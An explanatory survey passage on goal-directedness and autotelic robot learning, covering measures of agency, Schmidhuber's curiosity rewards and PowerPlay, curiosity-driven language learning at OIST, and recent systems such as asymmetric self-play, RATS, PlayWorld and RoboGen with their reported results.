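For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is ln 2. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for the coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative sign.

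A high score shows that a goal predicts the behaviour, but the behaviour could fit the goal by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

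Their mouse is on ice, where it slides the way it intended 75 per cent of the time and the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Trying to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and trying to go left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, these probabilities swap. A mouse that pursues the cheese and has had time to learn of the change will start trying to go left.

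The two approaches can disagree about a cloned controller. Suppose an arm reliably follows the cup until someone rewires the motors so that "left" moves the hand right. The frozen controller keeps sending "left" as the hand moves further away. Before the rewiring, it may have scored near the maximum on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, but by Kenton and colleagues' definition it was never an agent on its own. The people who trained it would notice the change and retrain it, so the agent is the controller together with its training process. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most controllers trained by reinforcement learning. A recurrent controller trained on many different wirings might count as an agent by itself, if it could detect the wiring from its first few movements and adjust.

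### A thermostat, a chess program and a robot that invents tasks

A thermostat set to 20 degrees stores a description of an outcome and compares it with the measured temperature. In a minimal sense, it has both parts of the definition that Colas and colleagues use. Its goal is a given one because a person set the dial, so a system can have a given goal without learning anything. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known this would happen. Colas and colleagues start from a stricter definition in psychology, which would exclude the thermostat by limiting goals to organisms that form a mental representation of a future outcome.

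Programmers give a chess program the goal of winning. A spectator might predict its next moves by supposing that it is trying to trap the queen, which looks like a chosen subgoal. But a program that searches possible moves and scores the resulting positions may not store any description of a trapped queen. Dennett's approach would still allow the spectator's description if it predicts the moves well. To choose subgoals in a fuller sense, the program would have to store "trap the queen" as a target and select later moves by whether they lead to it.

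The hierarchical robot controller, by contrast, stores an explicit description of each subgoal but has no test for whether it reached the subgoal. It gets the description by predicting a demonstrator. It belongs somewhere between copied goals and chosen subgoals.

When a language model supplies a robot's goals, whether they count as given or chosen depends on what we include in the system. Suppose a designer writes the prompt "suggest something useful to practise with these objects", a language model outputs "put the cup on the shelf", and a vision-language-action model carries it out. The model that moves the arm has a given goal, just as if a person had typed the instruction. The robot as a whole chose a practice goal, under a rule made up of the prompt and whatever the language model learned in training. If the robot never learns from carrying out the suggestions, however, it isn't really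 practising.

Suppose the language model can also rewrite the prompt. Something has to determine which rewrites are kept. If the designers keep only prompts that lead to faster learning, then faster learning is the robot's real standard, and rewriting the prompt does not change it. The standard changes only if the test for accepting a new prompt can change too.

### Whose goal is it if designers wrote the rule?

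One objection is that a robot never has goals of its own, because its designers wrote the rule it uses to choose them and so indirectly chose whatever it picks. Kenton and colleagues give this some support, since they attribute much of a simple agent's goal-directedness to the process that created it.

In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) note that "autonomy" literally means deciding one's own rules. They argue that a machine that did this with no regard for human needs would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They settle for a weaker autonomy, in which a system sets its own goals and learns from its own signals but people can still influence it by teaching. They model this on children, who choose what to play with and are not fully under their parents' control, but who also learn from adults which goals are worth pursuing.

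The comparison with children suggests a reply to the objection. People get hunger and curiosity from evolution, and upbringing shapes much of what they care about, yet we still say that a child who decides to build a tower is pursuing her own goal. If a goal couldn't be someone's own because it had an outside origin, nobody would have goals of their own.

This reply defeats the general objection, but it doesn't show that every robot with a selection rule is like the child. If the rule always selects "put the cup on the shelf", the designers have made the choice. If the rule favours whatever the arm is currently improving at, the choice depends on what the arm has tried and how it went, and the designers may be unable to predict it. It then makes more sense to call the goal the robot's own. Unlike a robot with a fixed rule, though, a child can grow up to reject the values she was raised with.

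## Curiosity and self-invented problems

A reinforcement learning agent learns to do whatever earns reward. If designers want it to try things nobody asked for, they need a reward that doesn't depend on a task. An intrinsic reward depends instead on the agent's own learning or surprise.

### A reward for surprise

In 1990 and 1991, Schmidhuber described a system that pairs a controller with a second network, a recurrent world model. The world model receives the observations and actions so far and predicts the next observation. After each step, the computer measures how wrong the prediction was and gives this error to the controller as a reward. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which proposes a newer reward of this kind, writes the original rule as

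r_t = e(s_t, a_t | θ_t)

where s_t is the situation, a_t is the action, θ_t stands for the world model's parameters at that moment, and e is the size of its error.

The controller is rewarded for actions whose results the world model predicts badly, and the world model learns from those results. Suppose a robot arm has never pushed a cup. The model can't predict where the cup will stop, so pushing it earns a high reward and the arm keeps doing it. Each push gives the model another example to learn from, so its errors shrink and the reward falls. Eventually the arm earns more by doing something else. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes this as the controller getting "bored".

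### Why noise defeats it, and how rewarding improvement helps

This only works if practice makes the errors go away. Schmidhuber noted in the same paper that, in a world with some randomness, the controller will concentrate on whatever is impossible to predict. Suppose the arm can also drop a coin, and the model has to predict how it lands, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Whatever number between 0 and 1 it predicts, its average error is 0.5. Dropping the coin therefore earns a high reward forever, although the model learns nothing from it.

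Schmidhuber's solution was to reward a fall in the error instead of the error itself. The table compares the two rules for three activities:

| Activity | Error before and after practice | Reward for error | Reward for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a coin (noise) | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.5 each time | 0 |
| Closing the gripper on air (mastered) | 0.01, then 0.01 | 0.01 each time | 0 |
| Sliding a cup (learnable) | 0.4, then 0.3 | 0.4, then 0.3 | 0.1 |

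Under the first rule, the coin always gives the larger reward, and the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.2 as the model learns. Under the second rule, only the cup gives any reward. If its error later falls from 0.3 to 0.25, the reward is 0.05, and once the error stops falling, the arm gets no more reward for continuing. The second rule rewards learning progress, the rate at which the agent's predictions improve.

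Measuring improvement takes some care, because single outcomes can be misleading. If the model predicts 0.6 for the coin, its error is 0.6 for tails and 0.4 for heads, so a tail followed by a head looks like an improvement of 0.2. Schmidhuber therefore added a confidence network that learns what error to expect on average for each situation and action. The reward is the change in this estimate:

r_t = c_before − c_after

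Here c_before is the expected error before the confidence network learns from the latest outcome, and c_after is the expected error afterwards. For the coin, the estimate might drift from 0.50 to 0.48 and back, giving rewards of 0.02 and then −0.02, which add up to zero. The controller learns to maximise the sum of these rewards over time, so it has to learn which actions are likely to improve the model.

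Schmidhuber tested this on a simulated agent in a two-dimensional world with 100 states, where some reactions to the agent's actions were random and others followed fixed rules. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent moved at random. The agent soon concentrated on the states where the model could still improve. The paper doesn't compare this agent with one that received the original reward for errors, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from fixing the noise problem.

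Rewarding improvement can also make an agent give up too early. If the model needs 200 pushes before its predictions of the cup get any better, the agent gets no more reward for those pushes than for dropping the coin. An agent can also become very good at predicting useless things, such as how a cup wobbles.

### PowerPlay: inventing a task and its solution together

An arm with either of these rewards has no description of what it is trying to achieve. It repeats actions because similar actions earned reward before. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) proposes a system that invents explicit tasks. Each task has an identifier, which the problem solver receives as input, and a procedure that checks whether the solver has succeeded. In the previous section's terms, these tasks are chosen practice goals.

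PowerPlay searches for a new task and a change to the solver at the same time:

1. Start with a solver, such as a recurrent network with random weights, and an empty list of tasks.
2. Generate a candidate pair, consisting of a new task and a modified copy of the solver.
3. Check that the current solver fails at the new task, that the modified solver succeeds at it, and that the modified solver can still do every task on the list.
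4. If any check fails, discard the pair and go back to step 2.
5. If all the checks succeed, store the task and the modified solver, which becomes the current one. Then go back to step 2.

Suppose a robot arm can already lift and slide a cup. PowerPlay rejects a candidate pair that adds turning the cup upside down, because the modified solver can no longer lift the cup. It rejects another that adds sliding the cup slightly further, because the current solver can already do that. A third pair adds rotating the cup a quarter turn and preserves the old skills. PowerPlay accepts this pair because it is the first to meet all the conditions, even if a more useful task would have come up later.

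Schmidhuber argues that searching for tasks as well as solutions can be easier than searching for solutions alone, because the system is free to pick a task that is easy to solve. The search also favours simple pairs of task and solution. It writes each pair as a string of bits and, in round m, gives a string of n bits 2^(m−n) steps of computing time. In round 10, a four-bit pair gets 64 steps and an eight-bit pair gets four. Each new round doubles these times.

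Retesting every old task after every change would become slow as the list of tasks grows. PowerPlay can reduce this work by recording which parts of the solver each task uses. If a change affects a connection that only three of 100 tasks use, only those three need retesting. On a physical robot, repeating an old task may be impossible because the surroundings have changed. Schmidhuber's strict version therefore replays the recorded observations and checks that the solver still produces the same actions.

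Schmidhuber argues that the system can't forever invent trivial tasks and solve each one with an unused part of the solver, because the solver eventually runs out of space and new solutions have to reuse parts of old ones. Solving an old task with less time or memory can also count as a new task, which favors more compact solvers. He expects truly new tasks to become harder to find over time, and says experiments are needed to study this.

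Users can add their own tasks, and Schmidhuber hopes that skills learned from self-invented tasks will help solve them. But he acknowledges that it will be possible to design tasks for which these skills don't help, and that they could even slow down the search for a solution.

### Sixty-seven ways to look at a photograph

Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*, tested the idea with two small networks. The first network had no memory and labelled points in a square as 0 or 1. Each new task was to change the label of one point without changing the labels the network had already learned. About half the search time went into simplifying the network. The line separating the two labels was nearly straight at first and became more curved as tasks accumulated.

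The second network was recurrent, had 1,120 connections, and moved a square window over a photograph of the city of Lugano. The window measured 81 by 81 pixels and gave the network 25 brightness values, with finer detail near the centre. At each step, the network could move the window up, down, left or right by up to 81 pixels, or leave it in place. It could also halt.

The tasks were less meaningful than "find the church tower". Each one started as a set of random numbers given to the network as an extra input. If the current network didn't halt within a time limit on this input, the computer randomly changed a few weights until a modified network did. The modified network's internal state when it halted became the correct answer for that task, and all later versions had to reproduce it. As with hindsight relabelling, the target came from what the network happened to do.

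In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the system solved 340 tasks it had set itself. Of these, 67 were new sequences of movements, up to 27 steps long. The other 273 made the network simpler or reduced the number of connections it used. Old tasks tended to need less computation over time, and the network produced fewer outputs while solving them.

The network typically used about 600 connections for a task, but learning a new task changed only 2.9 weights on average. The computer tried changing between one and 15 weights at a time, which would average eight if every number were equally likely. Small changes succeeded more often because they were less likely to damage old skills, and PowerPlay could check them faster.

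The experiments show that a recurrent network can keep learning self-invented tasks without losing the ability to solve old ones, at least on this small scale. They don't show that these skills are useful for anything else. Srivastava and colleagues gave the network no outside tasks, and left for future work whether PowerPlay helps a system learn such tasks faster. They also didn't use a physical robot or compare PowerPlay with another way of choosing tasks.

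The photograph also didn't test how PowerPlay handles noise, because the image never changed. Srivastava and colleagues say that noisy inputs cause it no problems, but also that it has to treat a noisy version of an old task as a new one. A flickering camera could therefore keep supplying new tasks for a long time, though they expect the solver to learn to ignore the noise eventually.

### One network for imitation, prediction and new tasks

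Testing PowerPlay's random changes becomes very slow for large networks, while gradient descent can train large networks efficiently when it has examples to learn from. Schmidhuber (2018), in *One Big Net For Everything*, proposed to combine the two by finding new skills through trial and error, then copying them into a single recurrent network, called ONE. For each new task, the procedure is:

1. Choose a task and, if necessary, a special input that identifies it.
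2. Train a copy of ONE on the task by trial and error. Spend equal time training a second network that starts without ONE's earlier learning, in case that learning gets in the way.
3. Record all observations, rewards and actions, including those from failed attempts.
4. Retrain ONE by gradient descent to reproduce the actions from successful attempts at this task and at earlier ones. At the same time, train it to predict the next observation in all the recordings.

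ONE imitates earlier networks through behaviour cloning. If a copy of ONE fails 19 times to put a cup on a shelf and then succeeds, ONE learns to reproduce only the actions from the last attempt, but it can use all 20 attempts to learn how cups move. Schmidhuber hopes that storing everything in one network will force it to reuse what different skills have in common. For example, a network that has learned to predict videos of people putting toys in boxes might need less practice to control a robot that does the same.

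The retraining can also connect skills to instructions. For example, one copy might learn to go to the north-east corner of a maze and another to the north-west corner. During training, each copy receives the matching spoken command but can ignore it, because it always has to go to the same place. When ONE learns from both sets of recordings, it has to use the command to determine which corner to go to.

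Retraining requires no further trials in the environment, which are expensive, but without them nobody checks whether ONE can still perform the skills. As with other cloned controllers, small errors could take it into situations that its recordings don't contain. PowerPlay rejects any change that makes an old task fail, but this procedure retrains ONE for a set amount of time. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a single round won't preserve everything perfectly and expects repeated rounds to improve the result.

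Self-invented tasks play a smaller part in this proposal than imitation and prediction. Schmidhuber mostly assumes that users supply the tasks, and refers to PowerPlay as a way for the system to find its own. He also describes a simpler method that only decides the order in which to learn a given set of tasks. It spends a fixed time on each one, skips those it can't solve, and tries them again after learning others. If it can't solve any of them, it doubles the time.

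The 2018 report contains no experiments and describes no working version of ONE. *World Models* (2018) reports experiments with a related agent, but that agent has separate parts for vision, memory and control instead of one network.

### A curious robot that follows commands

More recently, *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) tested whether curiosity helps a robot learn tasks that people set. The researchers, who work at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), trained a simulated robot to follow commands such as "push red cube". The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026.

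The robot resembled a small crane truck, with two wheels and a jointed arm. It had a 16-by-16-pixel camera that recorded colour and distance, 16 touch sensors, and sensors in its arm. Each command combined one of six actions with one of six colours and one of five shapes, for a total of 180. The robot trained on 60 of these and was tested on the other 120 to see whether it could understand new combinations. A trial lasted up to 30 steps, and the robot received an external reward if it carried out the command.

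The robot also received feedback in words. If it did something that matched any of the 180 commands, a "tutor voice" described what it had done, even if it had been given a different command. A robot that pushed the wrong object could therefore still learn what its action was called.

A recurrent network combined the information from all the senses and predicted what would come next. The total reward at each step was

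R_t = r_t + η · KL(q(z_t | o_t, h_{t−1}) ‖ p(z_t | h_{t−1})) + α · H

Here r_t is the external reward, the KL term is the curiosity reward, and H rewards the robot for varying its movements. The weights η and α set how much curiosity and varied movement count. The list of numbers z_t describes the current situation, and h_{t−1} is the previous hidden state. The network's estimate of z_t is p before the new observation o_t and q afterwards. If z_t is a single number and both estimates have a spread of 1, an observation that moves the estimate from 0 to 2 gives a KL term of 2, and one that moves it only to 0.1 gives 0.005.

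The robot gets this reward for finding out about its current situation, whereas Schmidhuber's learning progress rewards improvements in the world model. Random noise should produce little reward once the network has learned to ignore details that don't help it predict what comes next, though the command experiments did not test this.

Tinker and colleagues compared three versions of the robot: one without a curiosity reward, one with curiosity about sight, touch and the arm's position, and one that was also curious about the tutor's voice. They trained ten robots of each kind for 60,000 trials. Performance on new commands improved with each level of curiosity. The robots with the most curiosity succeeded 85.1 per cent of the time, and those without any 41 per cent. According to the caption of OIST's *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026), curiosity helped especially with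 complex tasks such as pushing.

After another 60,000 trials, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8 per cent. Curiosity therefore made learning about twice as fast but wasn't necessary. A more conventional recurrent controller almost never succeeded when it trained on all six actions, but it lacked both the predictive network and the curiosity reward, so its results can't show the effect of curiosity alone.

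The number of possible commands also mattered. When there were only 48, and the robots again trained on a third of them, even the curious robots succeeded at fewer than 30 per cent of the new ones. The smaller set gave them less practice at combining familiar words in different ways.

Partway through training, the curious robots often knocked objects over or did other things the command didn't call for. OIST's press release *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* describes this behaviour as play-like and quotes Tinker as saying that it helped the robots learn language faster. That is plausible, but the experiment varied the curiosity reward, not the amount of play. Some of the benefit may have come from the tutor, because robots curious about its voice had a reason to do things it would describe.

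Tinker also said that the robots achieved "what appears to be a genuine understanding of language". The robots could combine familiar words correctly in new commands, and their internal signals represented actions partly separately from colours. But 180 commands with a fixed structure are a very small part of language. Tinker and colleagues describe the setting as a simplified model of human development, and acknowledge that learning over 60,000 trials is slow.

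The experimenters, not the robots, chose the goals. They wrote the list of commands, the computer gave the robot one at the start of each trial, and the external reward depended on carrying it out. Curiosity affected only what the robot tried during the trial. Tinker and colleagues suggest that future robots could take a more active part by asking for guidance or negotiating a task's difficulty.

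## Robots that choose what to practise

Unlike the curious robots at OIST, which wait for a command, an autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") represents, selects and pursues its own goals and checks for itself whether it has reached them. PowerPlay did this on a very small scale, with a photograph. More recent systems do it with robot arms, mostly simulated, and many use a language model to suggest the goals.

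### The loop of an autotelic agent

Colas and colleagues describe the training of such an agent as a loop. For an arm with a cup on a table, one pass could go like this:

1. The agent observes where the cup is.
2. It samples a goal, such as having the cup 30 cm further to the right.
3. The goal-conditioned controller attempts to reach the goal.
4. The agent stores the observations and actions in its memory.
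5. It draws a batch of stored steps and relabels them with other goals, such as the position the cup actually reached (hindsight relabelling).
6. It computes its own reward for each step by applying its test for success.
7. It updates the controller by reinforcement learning.
8. It updates its goal space, its test for success and its way of sampling goals, then starts again.

The controller always learns. The parts in step 8 can learn too, but people often write some or all of them in advance:

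| Part | If people write it | If the agent learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a goal | The cup's target coordinates | A short list of numbers that a network extracts from camera images |
| Range of possible goals | Any point within the arm's reach | A model of the situations the agent has met so far |
| Test for success | Within 2 cm of the target | A network that estimates how far apart two situations are |
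| Way of sampling goals | Every goal is equally likely | Goals become more or less likely as the agent's results change |

Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if people wrote everything else. The label therefore depends on what we count as part of the agent. In hindsight experience replay, for example, the computer picked the goals at random. Counting that random choice as part of the agent makes the agent autotelic without changing its behaviour, so the table is more informative than the label.

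A learned goal space also has limits. An agent that models its past situations can only sample goals that resemble them, so it is unlikely to aim for a stack of cups if it has never seen one cup on top of another.

### Novelty, intermediate difficulty and learning progress

A robot arm that samples goals at random will waste much of its time on goals that are trivial or impossible. Three kinds of rule are commonly used to choose better goals.

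A novelty rule favours goals that the agent has rarely tried or reached. A simple version gives a goal the score 1/√(n + 1) after n attempts, so an untried goal scores 1 and a goal with 20 attempts scores about 0.22. An intermediate-difficulty rule favours goals that the agent reaches some of the time. If r is the success rate, the score 4r(1 − r) is highest at r = 0.5 and falls to 0 at r = 0 and r = 1. A third rule favours goals with high learning progress, measured for instance as the difference between the agent's recent and earlier success rates. This is progress in competence, whereas the curiosity rewards in the previous section measured progress in prediction.

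Suppose an arm has tried four goals 20 times each:

| Goal | Successes in first ten, then last ten | Success rate | 4r(1 − r) | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the cup on its handle | 0, then 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Put the cup on the shelf | 3, then 7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Drop a coin so that it lands heads up | 5, then 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Slide the cup | 10, then 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The arm has tried all these goals equally often, so novelty can't separate them. Intermediate difficulty rules out the first and the last but gives the shelf and the coin the same score. Colas and colleagues point out that a goal can have a middling success rate either because the agent is still learning it or because the outcome depends on chance. Only learning progress picks out the shelf.

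Progress is harder to measure than the table suggests. Two sets of ten coin drops typically differ by about two heads, which looks like a change of 0.2. Schmidhuber's curiosity reward let false gains and false losses cancel out. Many goal-choosing agents instead use the absolute value of progress, so that they notice forgetting. If the arm's success at sliding the cup drops from ten in ten to six in ten, the absolute change is 0.4 and the arm goes back to practising it. But with absolute values, the coin's false gains and false losses both count as progress. Some agents average progress over groups of similar goals, which should smooth out part of the noise.

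Balancing the cup on its handle scores 0 on both the difficulty and progress measures, but the arm might be able to learn it after mastering gentler movements. The agent therefore has to try low-scoring goals occasionally. Many systems do this with a bandit algorithm, which mostly picks the options that have scored highest so far but sometimes tries the others.

### One agent sets tasks for another

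In asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2018, a second agent sets the goals. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021) to train a simulated robot arm to rearrange objects on a table. They called the two agents Alice and Bob.

Alice controls the arm for a fixed number of steps, and the arrangement of objects at the end becomes the goal. Bob then controls an identical arm, starts from the original arrangement and has to reproduce Alice's. A goal is valid if Alice moved something and nothing fell off the table. She gets 1 point for a valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails. Bob gets 1 point for each object in its place and 5 more when all the objects are in place. Alice sets up to five goals in each game.

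Suppose Alice happens to leave one block on top of another. Bob can't stack yet, so Alice earns 6 points and learns to stack blocks more often. Once Bob can stack too, the same goal earns Alice only 1 point, so training pushes her towards harder goals without anyone having to write a sequence of lessons.

Every goal is also achievable, because Alice has just achieved it with the same kind of arm. Her movements can therefore serve as a demonstration. When Bob fails, the computer labels her movements with the goal they led to, and Bob learns from them by behaviour cloning alongside reinforcement learning. When Bob succeeds, the computer discards her movements, since she may have reached the arrangement by accident and in a roundabout way.

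Bob trained only on Alice's goals, and Plappert and colleagues then tested it on hand-designed tasks. Bob could push, flip, pick up and stack blocks, and a larger version of the system could set a table and solve simple puzzles with objects it had never encountered. Some comparison controllers failed completely on some block tasks, even though they had trained directly on those tasks.

In 2021 this was strong evidence that a robot controller can learn useful skills without human demonstrations or a list of tasks, but all the experiments took place in simulation. Plappert and colleagues overstate the result when they claim that the method works without "any human priors", because people chose the objects, decided what made a goal valid, and subtracted 3 points from Alice's score if she left an object outside a marked area.

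### RATS: practice before anyone gives an instruction

Unlike Alice, which can only set a goal by reaching it, a language model can propose one in words before any robot arm has tried it. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a system called RATS (Robotics Agent Teams) that sets goals this way. Its several language-model agents, each with its own instructions, propose tasks, write programs, check results and manage a memory.

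RATS controls the arm with short Python programs that its agents write, rather than training a neural network to move it. These programs call ready-made functions for tasks such as finding an object in a camera image, planning a grasp or opening the gripper. Researchers call this approach code as policy. The system learns by adding new functions to a library, and the language model itself doesn't change.

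One round of practice starts with a description of the scene, the current library and the last ten attempts. From these, a language model proposes several tasks, and a formula gives each one the score

N · F

N is the novelty of the task's combinations of object and skill. It is the average of 1/√(n + 1) over those combinations, where n is the number of earlier attempts at each one. F is the difficulty score 4r(1 − r), where r is an average over the skills the task requires.

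Zhang and colleagues published the details of one such choice. In round 15 of a practice run, the robot could reach a spray bottle, a black cloth, a tissue box and a cabinet. The language model proposed five tasks, all of them new, so N was 1 for every task that the program scored:

| Proposed task | Estimated r | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Close the cabinet's top drawer | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Pull the drawer further open | 0.90 | 0.36 |
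| Pick up the cloth | – | Rejected, because the simulator did not support it |
| Lift the tissue box | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Put the cloth in the drawer | 0.05 | 0.19 |

RATS chose the tissue box. Its lifting skill had worked in 5 of 12 earlier uses, a success rate of 0.42. For r, RATS uses the lower end of a confidence interval, so that one lucky success doesn't make a skill look reliable. This lowers r to 0.19, and 4 × 0.19 × 0.81 is about 0.62.

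Zhang and colleagues describe the ideal task as one with r near 0.5, but the cautious estimate shifts this preference, so that after 12 uses the score is highest for a skill that worked nine times rather than six. The formula also measures the skills a task requires, not the task itself, which the robot has never tried. Because the formula favours intermediate difficulty, it has the weakness described earlier, that a skill that works half the time by luck can look worth practising forever. The novelty term reduces this problem for familiar objects, because n grows with every attempt, but each new object starts again at 1.

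Once RATS has chosen a task, it goes through these steps:

1. One agent writes a plan, and another checks it against the scene.
2. A third agent turns the plan into a program. A checker rejects programs with errors, such as calls to functions that don't exist.
3. The program runs in the simulator.
4. Other agents judge whether the task succeeded and which steps went wrong. Where possible, they use the simulator's own record of where things are. Otherwise, a vision-language model judges from images.
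5. After a failure, an agent diagnoses the cause and the system tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
6. After a success, RATS extracts reusable functions from the program and adds them to the library. After a failure, it stores a short lesson.

New functions count as experimental. A function becomes "verified" once it has been used at least three times and has worked in at least half of those uses. RATS hides a function from future plans if it has been used at least ten times and has worked in no more than a fifth of those uses. In one run of 50 rounds, the library grew to 27 learned functions and the memory to 121 lessons.

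Four attempts on the tissue box failed, but they showed that the gripper wasn't centred on the box, and an agent drafted a function to correct this. In round 25, the robot learned to slide a shoe towards itself, and five rounds later it used the resulting function to slide a loudspeaker.

RATS's autotelic loop has an unusually open goal space, since a goal can be almost any sentence about the scene. In one of its two practice environments, an agent also writes the test for success, such as "the butter is on the plate", as part of the task file. The scoring formula, however, comes from Zhang and colleagues and stays the same throughout.

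### How much the practice helped

An agent that practises freely is hard to evaluate because nobody knows in advance which skills it will acquire. One option that Colas and colleagues list is to test it on outside tasks afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did this after freezing the skill library and switching off the task proposer.

The main comparison was with CaP-Agent0, a simpler coding agent that starts with the same ready-made functions but has never practised. On 60 held-out tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of the LIBERO benchmark with altered positions and tasks, RATS succeeded in 43.8 per cent of trials and CaP-Agent0 in 23.2 per cent. On 40 tasks from MolmoSpaces, a set of simulated homes, the figures were 38.0 and 21.0 per cent. Vision-language-action models did worse on LIBERO-PRO. The best, π0.5, reached 12.8 per cent, and π0 scored 0.

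These gains of 20.6 and 17.0 points overstate the effect of practice, because RATS also checks and corrects its work more thoroughly during the test. A second experiment on LIBERO-PRO separates the two effects:

| System used in the test | No practice | Random tasks | Tasks RATS chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaP-Agent0 | 23.2% | 24.7% | 32.3% |
| Full RATS system | 36.3% | 38.3% | 44.3% |

Practice on self-chosen tasks added 9.1 points for the simple agent and 8.0 for the full system. Better checking and retrying added 13.1 points without any practice. Practice on random tasks helped very little, so the choice of task seems to matter. But the comparison tests the task proposer as a whole, so it can't show how much the scoring formula contributed beyond the language model's suggestions.

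On MolmoSpaces, practice added only about 5 points with either system, and the effect varied by task. CaP-Agent0 went from 36 to 62 per cent at closing things but fell from 23 to 14 per cent at picking things up. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stored skill can do harm when the system applies it to a task it doesn't fit.

Practice also takes computing time. Fifty rounds used about 30 million language-model tokens, or half a million for each of the 60 test tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave CaP-Agent0 a comparable amount of extra computation for additional retries, it reached 26.0 per cent, compared with 32.3 per cent with the library. In a breakdown of ten rounds, choosing the task took 1.9 per cent of the tokens, while diagnosing failures took 40.5 per cent.

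All the practice and most of the tests took place in simulation. With functions learned in LIBERO-PRO, CaP-Agent0 improved from 40.3 to 49.1 per cent in RoboSuite, a different simulator. On a physical arm, the same functions raised its success at placing a cube in a bowl from 24 to 31 out of 80 trials, which could easily be chance. Functions from MolmoSpaces had a clearer effect, raising the physical arm's success at swapping two cubes or closing a drawer from 2 to 15 out of 60 trials. Some of what the robot practised therefore transferred to the real world, though it still failed most of the trials.

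### A robot that plays overnight to train a world model

Physical robots can also practise on their own. In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm at Princeton University played unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time. A vision-language model proposed an instruction based on what was on the table, such as pushing an object forward, and a vision-language-action model tried to carry it out. The first model varied the wording of its instructions because unfamiliar verbs and descriptions made the arm's behaviour more varied.

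Limits on the joints prevented drastic movements. If an object drifted towards the edge of the arm's reach, the vision-language model generated an instruction to bring it back. Yin and colleagues collected 30 hours of play this way, with objects that included a bowl, blocks and a towel.

The recordings of the arm's play trained a world model, which predicts what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. The model that controlled the arm never learned from the play, so the arm didn't get better at its tasks. Demonstrations are poor training data for a world model because they mostly show success. World models trained on them often predicted that the gripper would pick up an object when it actually missed.

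Yin and colleagues compared world models trained on six hours of robot play and six hours of human demonstrations, measuring how much the predicted images differed from the real ones. For successful movements, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.082 for play and 0.084 for demonstrations. The gap was larger for missed grasps, at 0.066 for play and 0.080 for demonstrations. The model trained on play was also used to predict the success rates of 18 controllers, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with their success rates on the real robot.

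They then used reinforcement learning inside the world model to improve controllers that had first learned from fewer than ten demonstrations. The controllers' success on the real robot rose by up to 65 per cent. The same training inside a world model built from demonstrations helped less and sometimes made controllers worse, because the controllers learned movements that succeeded only in the model's mistaken predictions.

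Like the curiosity-driven systems in the previous section, PlayWorld uses exploration to improve a world model, but it has no reward for surprise or progress. Its variety comes from the language model's suggestions and the arm's imprecise movements. Yin and colleagues note that much of the play was repetitive and that seeking out rare or uncertain events might work better. They also haven't tested the method outside a controlled laboratory.

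### Generating a task together with its simulation

Before a robot can practise in simulation, someone has to build the simulated scenes. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *RoboGen*, used generative models for most of this work. Their system first picks a random object from a list, such as a microwave, and gives the language model GPT-4 a description of the object's moving parts. GPT-4 might then generate the task "heat up a bowl of soup", which involves opening the door, putting the bowl inside, closing the door and turning the timer.

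RoboGen then builds the scene. GPT-4 lists the other objects the scene needs, and the program looks for matching 3D models in a database of more than 800,000. GPT-4 also sets their sizes and positions and whether the door starts open or closed. Next it splits the task into smaller ones and picks a method for each. It picks motion planning, which computes a path without collisions, to move the hand to the bowl, and reinforcement learning to turn the knob. GPT-4 also writes the reward for the reinforcement learning. The arm learns the small tasks in order. It trains on each one eight times and starts the next from the best result.

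Wang and colleagues report that their tasks are more diverse than those in earlier hand-built datasets. Diversity alone doesn't show that the skills would work on a physical robot, and their simulated arm used a suction cup to make grasping easier. A related system, GenSim2, provides some evidence on this. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a controller trained on GenSim2's generated tasks worked on real hardware without further training, and that adding those tasks to a small amount of real data improved performance by 20 per cent over the real data alone.

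In RoboGen, the same language model proposes the task and writes the reward that measures success. If the model is wrong about what heating soup involves, the arm may learn the wrong behaviour and still receive the maximum reward. Nguyen and colleagues observe that each step towards self-generated tasks removes another human check. They add that a person can at least read and correct a reward written as code, which is much harder with a preference stored in a network's weights.

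### Why the robot's own goals look like ours

The goals in PowerPlay's photograph experiment started as random numbers and had no meaning to people. RATS and RoboGen, by contrast, propose goals such as closing drawers and heating soup, because their language models learned from human text what people do with drawers and microwaves. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) describe this knowledge as a culture's accumulated common sense. It keeps the robot from spending time on goals such as changing the colour of the sky.

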